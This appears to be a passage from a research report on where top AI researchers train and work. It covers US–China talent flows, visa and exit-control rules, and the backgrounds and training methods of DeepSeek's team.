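| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST (South Korea) |
| 4 | Stanford University | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon University | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford University |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
| 9 | University of California, Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
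| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

The number of American institutions in the top ten fell from eight to four, and the number of Chinese institutions rose from two to five. KAIST climbed twelve places. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, rose from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking (Stan).

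The list ranks institutions by how many conference authors they have. This favours large universities with many doctoral students, so Google's fall in the ranking is weak evidence that it has lost researchers.

Chinese universities are even more dominant in first degrees. Nine of the ten that trained the most authors in The Economist's sample are in China. Tsinghua alone trained 4 percent of all authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT, the leading American university.

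### Counts of the wider workforce

Surveys that include more of the AI workforce rank countries differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from a Stanford University institute, uses data from the company Zeki on people who produce AI research, datasets or models. The data leave out China. They include 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the UK and 31,450 in Canada. Stanford HAI states that the US has more AI talent than any other country, which seems to contradict Carnegie, but Zeki's data can't be used to compare the US with China.

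Stanford HAI counts more than eight times as many people in India as in South Korea, which has 5,960, but in The Economist's chart South Korea leads by almost nine to one. India evidently has a large AI workforce, but very few of them publish at the most selective conference, while the proportion in South Korea is much higher. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether a country wants to apply AI widely or develop new methods.

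interface, whose data also lack China's domestic workforce, likewise puts the United States first and India second. Its strictest category, AI researchers and engineers, contains about 17,000 people in Germany. Stanford HAI finds nearly three times as many "top" authors and inventors there, so "top" must mean something much less selective in its data than in the conference surveys.

Unlike Carnegie's totals, these two sources measure recent movement. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The 12-month rolling average of net arrivals fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The large American surplus in Carnegie's survey built up over many years, so a few years of low arrivals would reduce it only slowly.

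The evidence on movement to and from Europe is mixed. interface finds that more AI workers now move from the US to Europe than the reverse, for the first time in its data. It also describes Germany as a growing centre, where the share of AI workers who trained in the country rose from 46 to 49.8 percent between April 2024 and September 2025. Stanford HAI, however, finds that Germany lost slightly more people than it gained in 2025. Both could be right if Germany gained Americans while losing people to other countries. Many people moved to Canada around 2020, but it had a net loss in 2025. India had the largest net loss of the countries in the data.

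interface also reports that Chinese-trained workers are becoming a smaller part of the AI workforce abroad. Between the same two dates their share fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent in the United States, from 6.2 to 4.5 percent in France and from 15.3 to 10.8 percent in Singapore. Among NeurIPS authors in the US, by contrast, Carnegie found that the Chinese-trained share had risen since 2022. Top researchers may simply behave differently from the wider workforce. But interface's three declines are suspiciously alike, at 27, 27 and 29 percent of the original share within 17 months. Conditions for Chinese workers differ a great deal between the three countries, so a change in how the underlying career profiles cover Chinese graduates may explain part of the drop. interface itself attributes it to Chinese recruitment programmes and to pressure on Chinese scientists in the US.

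### The top 2 percent

The most recent survey of the top 2 percent, researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, covers the December 2022 conference. MacroPolo found that the US was "far and away the leading destination" for this group.

These results predate most of the changes described above, and China's retention rate may well have risen among the top 2 percent too since then. The closest newer evidence is 鉅亨網's report that the United States led by about 10 points among oral presentations at ICLR 2026. That analysis counts papers by institution instead of tracing people, so it can't be used to update MacroPolo's result, but it suggests that the United States still led in the most selective group in 2026.

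## How much do United States labs depend on researchers from China, and could they lose them?

More than a third of the top AI researchers working in the United States earned their first degree in China, slightly more than earned it in the US. Almost nine in ten of the China-educated researchers who were already working in the US in 2019 were still there six years later, so a sudden exodus looks unlikely. American labs are more likely to lose the next generation, because new graduates increasingly stay in China or return soon after finishing their studies abroad.

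### Chinese-origin researchers in the American workforce

The share follows from Carnegie's counts for 2025, which 세계일보's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* sets out. Of the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees, 21.2 percent work in the United States:

5,903 × 21.2% = about 1,250 people

1,250 ÷ 3,514 = 36% of the top researchers working in the US

About 1,210 people with American first degrees also work in the US, or 35 percent of the total. The remaining 1,050 or so come from everywhere else. The US has therefore drawn more top researchers from China than from all other foreign countries combined.

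The same calculation for Carnegie's 2022 sample gives 32 percent for Chinese first degrees and about 38 percent for American ones, so researchers with American first degrees were still the larger group. This matches the rise of four percentage points that the Carnegie Endowment reports.

The next table adds figures from the random samples. The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang, MacroPolo's 2022 figures from KrASIA, and The Economist's figures from VnEconomy.

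| Conference | Survey | First degree in China | First degree in US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 27% | 31% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 38% | – |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 32% | 38% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 36% | 35% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 35% | – |

The random samples don't confirm that the share has risen since 2022. MacroPolo's 38 percent has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so the share could have moved either way. Both 2025 figures may be a little high, Carnegie's because of which authors it could trace and The Economist's because it includes American companies' staff in China. The share was probably just over a quarter in 2019 and has probably been about a third or slightly more since 2022.

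The share has held up even though a much smaller proportion of Chinese graduates now work in the US, because the number of Chinese graduates at the conference has grown very fast. If Carnegie's percentages hold for all authors, the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the US rose from about 1,400 in 2022 to 3,100 in 2025. Their share of the whole conference fell by 17 percent, but the share of everyone else working in the US fell by 31 percent, so American dependence on China grew in Carnegie's data.

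If all 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in Carnegie's sample moved to China, China's lead over the US would grow from 1.2:1 to 2.4:1. That is an upper limit, not a forecast. Simon (2026) points out in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that many scientists and engineers from China are now American citizens.

The 36 percent figure applies only to people who publish at the most selective conference. Among all AI workers in the US, the Chinese-trained share is below 8 percent, according to the think tank interface, so the US depends on Chinese-trained workers most in research.

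### Inside Meta and OpenAI

Conference surveys miss many researchers at the leading companies, but a few lists of names have become public. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). On a leaked list of the lab's initial staff, 50 percent were from China (凤凰网).

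Meta chose those 11 names to impress people, so they are weak evidence about its ordinary staff. But Metz and Tan report that Meta's AI work relied heavily on Chinese talent even before the new lab. New hires in the AI division often hear a joke that they need to know two languages, Hack (Meta's own programming language) and Mandarin. Meta also received approval in 2025 for about 6,300 H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Only Amazon received more. Meta's total covers every nationality and kind of job.

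OpenAI's figure is much lower. The Economist found that 15 percent of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, which would be about 72 of the 483. But not everyone on that list is a researcher. If half of them did no research and had no Chinese degree, 30 percent of the researchers would have one.

Meta's 11 were counted by birthplace and OpenAI's contributors by where they earned their degrees, while the leaked list could use either measure. Together, the figures suggest that researchers from China are a large minority at OpenAI and perhaps half of Meta's most prominent AI team. Neither company could replace them quickly, because most people with comparable experience work for its competitors.

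### The researchers who stayed

American institutions have kept most of the Chinese-origin researchers they already had. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 worked for Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The margin of error for the 87% is about 7 percentage points.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Many trained at American universities and have moved from academia to American companies since 2019.

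They stayed even though, from 2018, the US government introduced or discussed restrictions on Chinese students, including a complete ban. Applicants waited a long time for visa renewals, and prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Even so, the share who remained, 87 percent, is close to the historical rate of around 90 percent for Chinese researchers who came to the US for a doctorate.

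Official data on a much larger group are consistent with this. Simon cites National Science Foundation figures showing that, of Chinese science and engineering PhDs who graduated between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, 85 to 95 percent were still in the US at least five years later. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, a slightly lower share, 83 percent, were there in 2023. These data cover every field of science and engineering, not just AI.

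The ten who went to China had unusual influence. Two founded companies, two took leadership positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. So when a few researchers leave, a country can lose more than their number suggests.

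Ten departures to China over six years come to about 1.7 percent of the group a year. If the same rate applied to all of the estimated 3,100 Chinese-origin conference authors in the US, about 55 would return every year. That is about one a week, so even weekly news reports of well-known scientists returning would not show that the rate had changed.

### Why more may now be returning

Chinese companies are trying harder to bring people back. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to Meta's home town in California, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries, and the cost of living in China is lower. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recruited Wu Yonghui, a Google vice president who had helped develop the Gemini models. Tencent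 made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to keep them from leaving (Stan). Damien Ma, who led Carnegie's survey, thinks Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on the study. But US companies still generally pay much more, according to Mint. Both may be true if Chinese companies match American salaries only for the people they want most.

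Local governments add to these offers. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees, and Shanghai's Pudong district offers up to about $14.7 million in project funding for top young scientists. Some returnees told Mint they had found it harder to reach leadership positions in the US or were tired of worrying about visas. Others had personal reasons, such as ageing parents.

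More Chinese students and researchers are also returning from abroad across all fields. China's Education Ministry counted 535,600 students returning in 2025, up from 415,600 in 2023. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of Chinese researchers leaving the US, a trend that has been accelerating since the 2010s. These figures are not specific to AI, and students who return after a one-year master's degree have little relevance to frontier AI.

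Surveys of doctoral students' plans conflict. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, 59 percent planned to return to China after graduating, up from 38 percent in 2024. In an official census of 6,700 Chinese nationals who received American doctorates between July 2023 and June 2024, four in five intended to stay in the United States. The census is more reliable because it covers nearly everyone who graduates, but it is older and includes only the US. The LinkedIn figure's 21-point jump in one year is large enough to suggest that different kinds of people answered each year.

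The best evidence specific to AI comes from The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors. Among Chinese-origin researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This seems at first to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only ten in 100 went back.

The two findings fit together if recent graduates behave differently from established researchers. Suppose 12 percent of the older generation had returned by 2019, and a tenth of the other 88 percent followed over the next six years. About 21 percent of that generation would then be in China by 2025. For the overall figure to reach 28 percent, newer graduates must have returned more often:

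if they are half of the 2025 group: (28 − 0.5 × 21) ÷ 0.5 = 35%

if they are three-quarters of it: (28 − 0.25 × 21) ÷ 0.75 = 30%

On these assumptions, about a third of recent graduates go back, compared with an eighth in the 2019 survey. The calculation treats Sheehan and Zhuang's group as typical of everyone who studied abroad. That may be wrong, because The Economist's figures also include people who trained in countries such as Britain and Singapore. Still, it shows that American labs could keep almost all of their experienced Chinese researchers while a growing share of each new class leaves.

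Many more researchers from China never come to the US. About two-thirds of Chinese-origin authors now either stay in China from the start or return there, and Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about losing new arrivals than about the departure of people already in the US.

### American visa rules

Most Chinese-origin researchers who reach the US arrive as graduate students, so rules about student visas affect them before rules about work visas do.

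The most important restriction is probably Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020. It restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in military-civil fusion, China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. The US government wants to prevent them from taking technology and intellectual property home (InfoCom). The proclamation can exclude a student because of the university they attended, even if their own research is harmless. According to 凤凰网, Ma called for its repeal in the Washington Post in November 2026, so it was evidently still in force then.

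The $100,000 fee for H-1B visas has attracted more attention, but nobody currently has to pay it. Trump introduced it in September 2025 and a year later extended it to September 2027. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it, and a court in California did the same on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. The government has appealed against the Massachusetts decision and intends to collect the fee if it wins.

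Even if the fee returned, it would not apply to most of the Chinese researchers whom American labs hire from American universities. It covers workers entering from abroad and exempts people already in the country who change visas (Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*). OpenAI could hire someone with a new Stanford doctorate and a student visa without paying the fee, but it would have to pay to hire an engineer directly from Beijing.

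The Department of Homeland Security has separately proposed a $103,265 fee for some H-1B visa petitions that count towards the annual limit. Pabian Law (2026), an American law firm, still listed it as a proposal in November. If the final version includes graduates already in the US, it could affect far more AI researchers than the blocked fee would.

The department also tried to limit how long students may stay. A rule it published in July 2026 would have admitted most students for no more than four years at a time, and those who needed longer, as many doctoral students do, would have had to apply for an extension. A federal judge struck the rule down on 16 November (National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*). The next day another judge suspended guidance that would have barred foreign students from internships unless their degree required them (Jackson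 Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules*, 2026). Doctoral students in AI often intern at the companies that later employ them.

Of these measures, only the 2020 proclamation was in effect in late November 2026. The others may discourage people anyway, since a student choosing between Beijing and Berkeley has to guess what the rules will be five or six years later. Many Chinese researchers in the US already have trouble getting visas and avoid travelling abroad in case officials refuse to let them back in (Metz and Tan).

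### China's visas and exit controls

China has tried to attract foreign researchers as well as bring its own home. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The visa might help researchers from China who have become American citizens to return, but so far few people trained in the US have moved to China.

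China has also made it harder to leave the country. In April 2026 the Chinese government blocked Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots (Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026)). It also barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and other senior managers from leaving China over the sale.

China's new exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets the authorities ban citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for these bans. A trade lawyer quoted in Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks* (2026) thinks the rules give the authorities a clearer way to restrict people at private companies, and that the words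 "may endanger" leave officials a lot of discretion.

A separate provision covers citizens who do something illegal abroad that endangers national security. The authorities can bar them from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. In some cases officials don't have to tell the person about a ban, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). China's internet regulator says the rules target illegal activity and will not affect ordinary travellers.

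These controls could work against China's efforts to bring researchers back. They should help China retain AI researchers by making it riskier for them to take jobs in the United States. But researchers who have already left may also avoid returning for a trial year, or even visiting family, if they think officials might decide that their work abroad broke a rule. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

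American rules have a similar effect, since a researcher who leaves the US may not get back in. The two governments are making it harder to have a career in both countries, so people who might have moved back and forth will have to choose one. Most of the established researchers would probably choose the US, where they have jobs, homes and families, but students finishing a first degree in China have less reason to.

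### Are Chinese researchers a security risk?

People who favour restrictions fear that Chinese nationals at American labs could steal secrets and pass them to the Chinese government. Simon, who opposes broad restrictions, accepts that theft of intellectual property, illicit technology transfer and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real problems. Metz and Tan also think the fears have some basis. They cite a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker got into the company's internal messages and stole details of its technology. That case shows that OpenAI had secrets worth stealing, but not that employees from China took them.

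Knowledge can also leave legally when researchers go home with years of experience, including know-how that no export control covers. The Hoover Institution found that most of the DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States returned to China, however long they had stayed. This shows that a leading Chinese lab benefits from American training, but it doesn't show how common it is for researchers to return, because anyone who works for DeepSeek is likely to live in China.

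Simon, by contrast, argues that the US has gained far more than it has lost. American universities attract talented students from China, most of whom spend their most productive years in the US, publishing papers, founding companies and filling jobs in laboratories. He favours keeping universities open and protecting clearly defined sensitive areas. Matt Sheehan likewise thinks the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, considers a wider crackdown a threat to American companies' lead (Metz and Tan).

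Suspicion can also drive away people who had no intention of leaving. Lu Wuyuan, a medical researcher, had lived in the US for three decades and become a citizen when the National Institutes of Health investigated him in 2018 over alleged undisclosed ties with China. He said his university had known about and encouraged his work with Chinese universities. In 2020 he gave up his tenured post and moved to Shanghai (Mint). In AI, another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, but he joined Google and stayed in the United States.

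As a rough calculation, suppose the US admits 100 Chinese-origin researchers and they behave like the 2019 group. Six years later, 87 would still be working in the US and ten would be in China with whatever they had learned. If the US had kept all 100 out, China might have nearly all of them. Exclusion would make sense only if the knowledge each returnee takes home harms the US more than the work of about nine researchers who stay benefits it. The bar would be even higher if the comparison included China's benefit from having the researchers who would otherwise have stayed in the US.

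The threshold is lower if more people return. If 30 of the 100 went home and the rest stayed, it would fall to a little over two. The case for openness therefore depends partly on researchers wanting to stay in the US, so measures that encourage them to leave weaken it.

The argument for screening also depends on what the researchers know. Much AI research is public, and the two countries produce a lot of it together. Since 2018, American and Chinese researchers have written joint papers more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to an analysis by the company alphaXiv that Metz and Tan describe. Keeping people out does little to protect methods that anyone can read about. But a single researcher at a frontier lab may know about an unpublished training method that took thousands of chips to discover, and the harm from losing it could easily outweigh the value of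 nine ordinary careers. So the argument for screening is much stronger for a few positions at a few companies than for graduate students in general.

### How slowly visa changes reach the surveys

Surveys of working researchers give poor early warning because a visa decision takes years to affect their results. A student whom Proclamation 10043 kept out in autumn 2020 might otherwise have published a first conference paper in 2022 or 2023 and finished a doctorate around 2025 or 2026. The 2022 survey would therefore have shown only the start of the effect. Carnegie's 2025 survey was the first that could have shown most of it, and Carnegie published the results more than six years after the proclamation.

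The total number of foreign researchers also responds slowly to changes in recruitment, because it includes many who are already established. If a country starts with 1,000 foreign researchers, gains 100 each year and loses 2.3 percent of the total each year (the US loss rate for the 2019 group), it will have about 1,226 after three years. If a new visa rule halves arrivals from the first year, it will have about 1,079, which is only 12 percent lower than without the rule and still higher than at the start. Conference surveys respond somewhat faster, since many authors are young, but they come out only every few years.

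If the survey stays on its three-year cycle, the next one will cover the 2028 conference and appear in 2029. It will be the first to show much of the effect of the visa disputes and exit rules of 2025 and 2026. Student numbers change sooner. According to Simon, the number of Chinese students in the US peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Simon's breakdown by subject implies about 266,000 in 2024–25, a fall of more than a quarter. These figures include undergraduates and students of every subject. Students who would have begun a doctorate in 2024 would be looking for jobs around 2029 or 2030, so most of the decline has yet to affect American labs.

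## Can a team trained mostly at home build frontier models?

If fewer Chinese students train abroad, Chinese labs will depend more on people trained at home. The best-documented example of such a team is DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 came out in January 2025 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared as a preview four months earlier. All the lead researchers on R1 whose education outsiders could trace earned their degrees in China, so a team trained mostly at home can come close to the frontier. Some people at DeepSeek have spent time outside China, however, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the case when it describes China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country.

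### Two studies of DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and used their profiles to list the institutions where each had studied or worked. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4.

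| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| People on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| People on every paper with only Chinese affiliations | 14 | 10 |

The 53.5 percent figure excludes the 85 authors with no known affiliation. If all of them had worked abroad, the share with purely Chinese careers would be 41 percent, and if none had, it would be 65 percent. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range. In the first study, the ten authors with a profile but no affiliation had published very little, so they were probably junior staff, whom a Chinese company is likely to hire locally.

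However, the 197 people credited on V3 include 30 data annotators and 17 people who worked in business and compliance. These percentages count everyone equally, so an annotator who has never left China has the same weight as a researcher who developed a new training method.

The 31 people who appear on all seven papers are a better guide to the core of the team, and only ten of them have purely Chinese careers on record. This is weaker evidence against the home-grown account than it looks, because the figure of ten is doubtful. The earlier study also found 31 people on all of the first five papers, and anyone on all seven must be among them, so if both studies counted authors in the same way, these are the same people. But the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to ten in about a year. A change in the data seems a more likely explanation than four of them taking posts abroad while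 DeepSeek went on crediting them.

### Affiliations that may belong to someone else

OpenAlex has to work out which publications belong to which person, which is hard because many Chinese researchers share a name. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and FuelCell Energy, which are unlikely places to find people who build language models. Zegart and Johnston also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States. But Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and ran a Chinese hedge fund, so his profile may well include another person's papers.

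Mistakes like these make the team look more international than it is. The catalogue can also make it look less international, because it would not show a master's degree that someone took abroad without publishing anything.

Mistaken identity may also explain why only 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries are now in China. The Hoover Institution presents that share as a failure of American retention, but it is surprisingly low for people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. Some of the other 30 percent may have left DeepSeek or contributed from elsewhere, and others may be different people with the same names.

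The 80 authors with any US affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, and the Hoover Institution concludes that they are the most accomplished group. The average may mislead because a few people can account for most of it. In the 2025 study, authors with US affiliations averaged 2,168 citations, but their median was 565. The average would also rise a lot if OpenAlex mistakenly credited just one author with a senior medical researcher's papers.

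Citations also rose because DeepSeek became famous. Each new citation of R1 adds to the count of everyone credited on it. The Hoover Institution accepts that this explains part of the rise in median citations from 249 to 681, so the 2026 figures are weak evidence of how experienced the team was when it built R1.

The 2025 figures are more useful for that purpose, because Zegart and Johnston collected them only a month after R1's release. They used the figures to challenge the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced researchers. DeepSeek's core group, the 31 people on every paper, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. But the OpenAI figure covers its whole list, and the median for DeepSeek's whole list was 249. The core group had solid publication records, but the figures do not show that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced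 than OpenAI's.

### Where the lead researchers took their degrees

The R1 paper names 18 core contributors and 176 others. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors held a degree from outside China.

Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, looked for online biographies of the core contributors to several DeepSeek papers and of people the papers marked as having left, 31 people in all. He found educational information for 22. Every core contributor to R1 he could trace had studied in China from first degree to graduate school. But in an earlier version of the essay, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Study*, he listed at least five of R1's 18 core contributors as having no education he could find online. Unless The Economist had better information, its "none" covers at most 13 people.

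These findings do not rule out foreign affiliations in the same group. Zegart and Johnston connect Qihao Zhu with Carnegie Mellon University and Zhihong Shao with the University of Michigan, while College Towns lists their doctorates as coming from Peking University and Tsinghua. Both accounts could be right, because students often visit a foreign laboratory without taking a degree there. Allen found one team member who had been a visiting student at Stanford. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with US affiliations had spent just one year in the United States.

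Some members of the wider team took degrees abroad. Zizheng Pan earned a doctorate at Monash University in Australia and interned at Nvidia, and Xingchao Liu earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. Both worked on DeepSeek-VL2, which handles images as well as text.

Of the 13 advisers Allen lists, eight have only Chinese degrees, though he had expected the team's professors, at least, to have trained in the West. Four of the 13 did work for Microsoft, three of them at its research lab in Asia, so some of DeepSeek's researchers learned from scientists at an American company without having to leave China.

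Most members of a strong AI team evidently don't need to train abroad, and the same seems true of the people who led R1. The evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek could have succeeded without the minority who trained abroad, or that the team worked in isolation from foreign research.

### Getting more from each calculation

DeepSeek's researchers have made their models cheaper to train and run. V3, which came out in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Most layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This design, known as a mixture of experts, saves compute because the number of calculations in training depends mainly on the active parameters:

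training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need about 18 times as many calculations. It would probably also be a better model, so the real saving is smaller. In DeepSeek's own comparison of two complete models, V2, a mixture of experts from May 2024, performed better than the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model and cost 42.5 percent less to train.

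DeepSeek improved the mixture of experts, a design others had invented. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalising the model during training for using its experts unevenly, but the penalty can interfere with learning. For V3, DeepSeek instead adjusted the router directly, making it slightly less likely to send the next token to busy experts and slightly more likely to send it to idle ones.

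V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. The widely repeated claim that V3 cost only $6 million comes from this number, but DeepSeek says the cost figure covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston report expert estimates that put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. Finding the methods that made the final run cheap took far more computing power than the run itself.

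DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning to V3 through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its scores. DeepSeek used GRPO, which gives the model the same problem several times and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely in future. Earlier methods usually trained a second large model to predict the scores, and GRPO saves compute by doing without one. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples. R1-Zero still learned to reason, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read.

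For V4, which came out in April 2026, the team concentrated on long texts. While a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and fills up the chips' memory. DeepSeek had already shrunk it by 93.3 percent in V2 by compressing each entry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two further steps:

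1. Some layers merge the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one, then look up only the merged entries that seem most relevant. If a layer merged every four entries, a million tokens would leave 250,000, and the model would use a small selection of those.
2. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry but look at all of the results, which gives the model a rough view of the whole text.

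DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27 percent of the calculations per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needed. The savings would be smaller for short texts. They matter for reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the cache again by letting several layers share one cache.

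### Learning from published research

DeepSeek's papers show that it uses technology from overseas. V4 is still a version of Google's Transformer, and DeepSeek trained it with Muon, an optimisation method that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. The papers therefore don't support the contrast that Zhang, a commentator quoted in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, draws between DeepSeek and teams that rely on overseas technology.

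Other parts of V4 combine other groups' ideas with DeepSeek's own. For example, another group proposed hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because signals could grow as they passed through. Its researchers fixed this by restricting the table of numbers that mixes the signals. None of the numbers can be negative, and every row and column must add up to 1, so the mixing can't amplify the signals. To do this, they had to understand why the original method became unstable.

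DeepSeek is therefore evidence of what researchers trained at home can do when they can read the rest of the world's papers. A team without that access might have done much worse.

### How close each model came to the frontier

| Model | Release | Standing at release, by DeepSeek's account |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Comparable to leading closed models |
| R1 | January 2025 | Comparable to the December 2024 version of o1 on reasoning |
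| V4-Pro | April 2026 | About 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning |

The R1 result was the most impressive because reasoning models were new. OpenAI had kept its training method for o1 secret, so DeepSeek had to work out its own. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that such a model was possible, which was a large advantage that OpenAI didn't have.

V4 was less of a surprise. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scored higher on reasoning tests than GPT-5.2 but slightly lower than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks where a model must carry out many steps by itself, it came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old. The research firm Trivium China (2026) called V4's performance disappointing after the high expectations that V3 and R1 had created.

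The gap seems to have been no smaller in 2026 than in early 2025, even though DeepSeek credited more authors and its core group had another year of experience. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek chose the tests and estimated its own distance from the frontier. A small gap also doesn't prove that the team invented everything it needed. When V4 was released, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted White House accusations that mainly Chinese organisations were extracting capabilities from other companies' models on a large scale.

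### Liang Wenfeng on hiring and chips

Liang chose to hire locally. He said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas, and that the top 50 experts might not be in China, but perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself (quoted in Allen). The Star's *Brainpower or state control?* (2025) notes that many other Chinese technology companies look for people who trained abroad.

Local hiring wasn't necessarily cheap. Allen cites a January 2025 analysis that found DeepSeek regularly recruited at Peking University and Zhejiang University, gave new staff flexible roles and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. DeepSeek may have succeeded partly because it could pick the best graduates of China's best universities, which most Chinese companies can't do.

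Liang saw chips as a bigger obstacle than people or money. In 2024 he said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money. But the company had a head start on chips too. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had spent years stockpiling them and building supercomputers to analyse financial data before he founded DeepSeek in 2023, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.

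By 2026 money seemed to have become a problem as well. Trivium China reports that DeepSeek was looking for outside funding for the first time, to keep its staff and buy more computing power. It argues that the shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to invent more efficient methods but also limits how far the company can go. The size of V4 fits this. By the formula above, V4-Pro's main training run took only about three times as many calculations as V3's, 16 months later:

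(49 billion × 33 trillion) ÷ (37 billion × 14.8 trillion) ≈ 3

### How much later would a weaker team have arrived?

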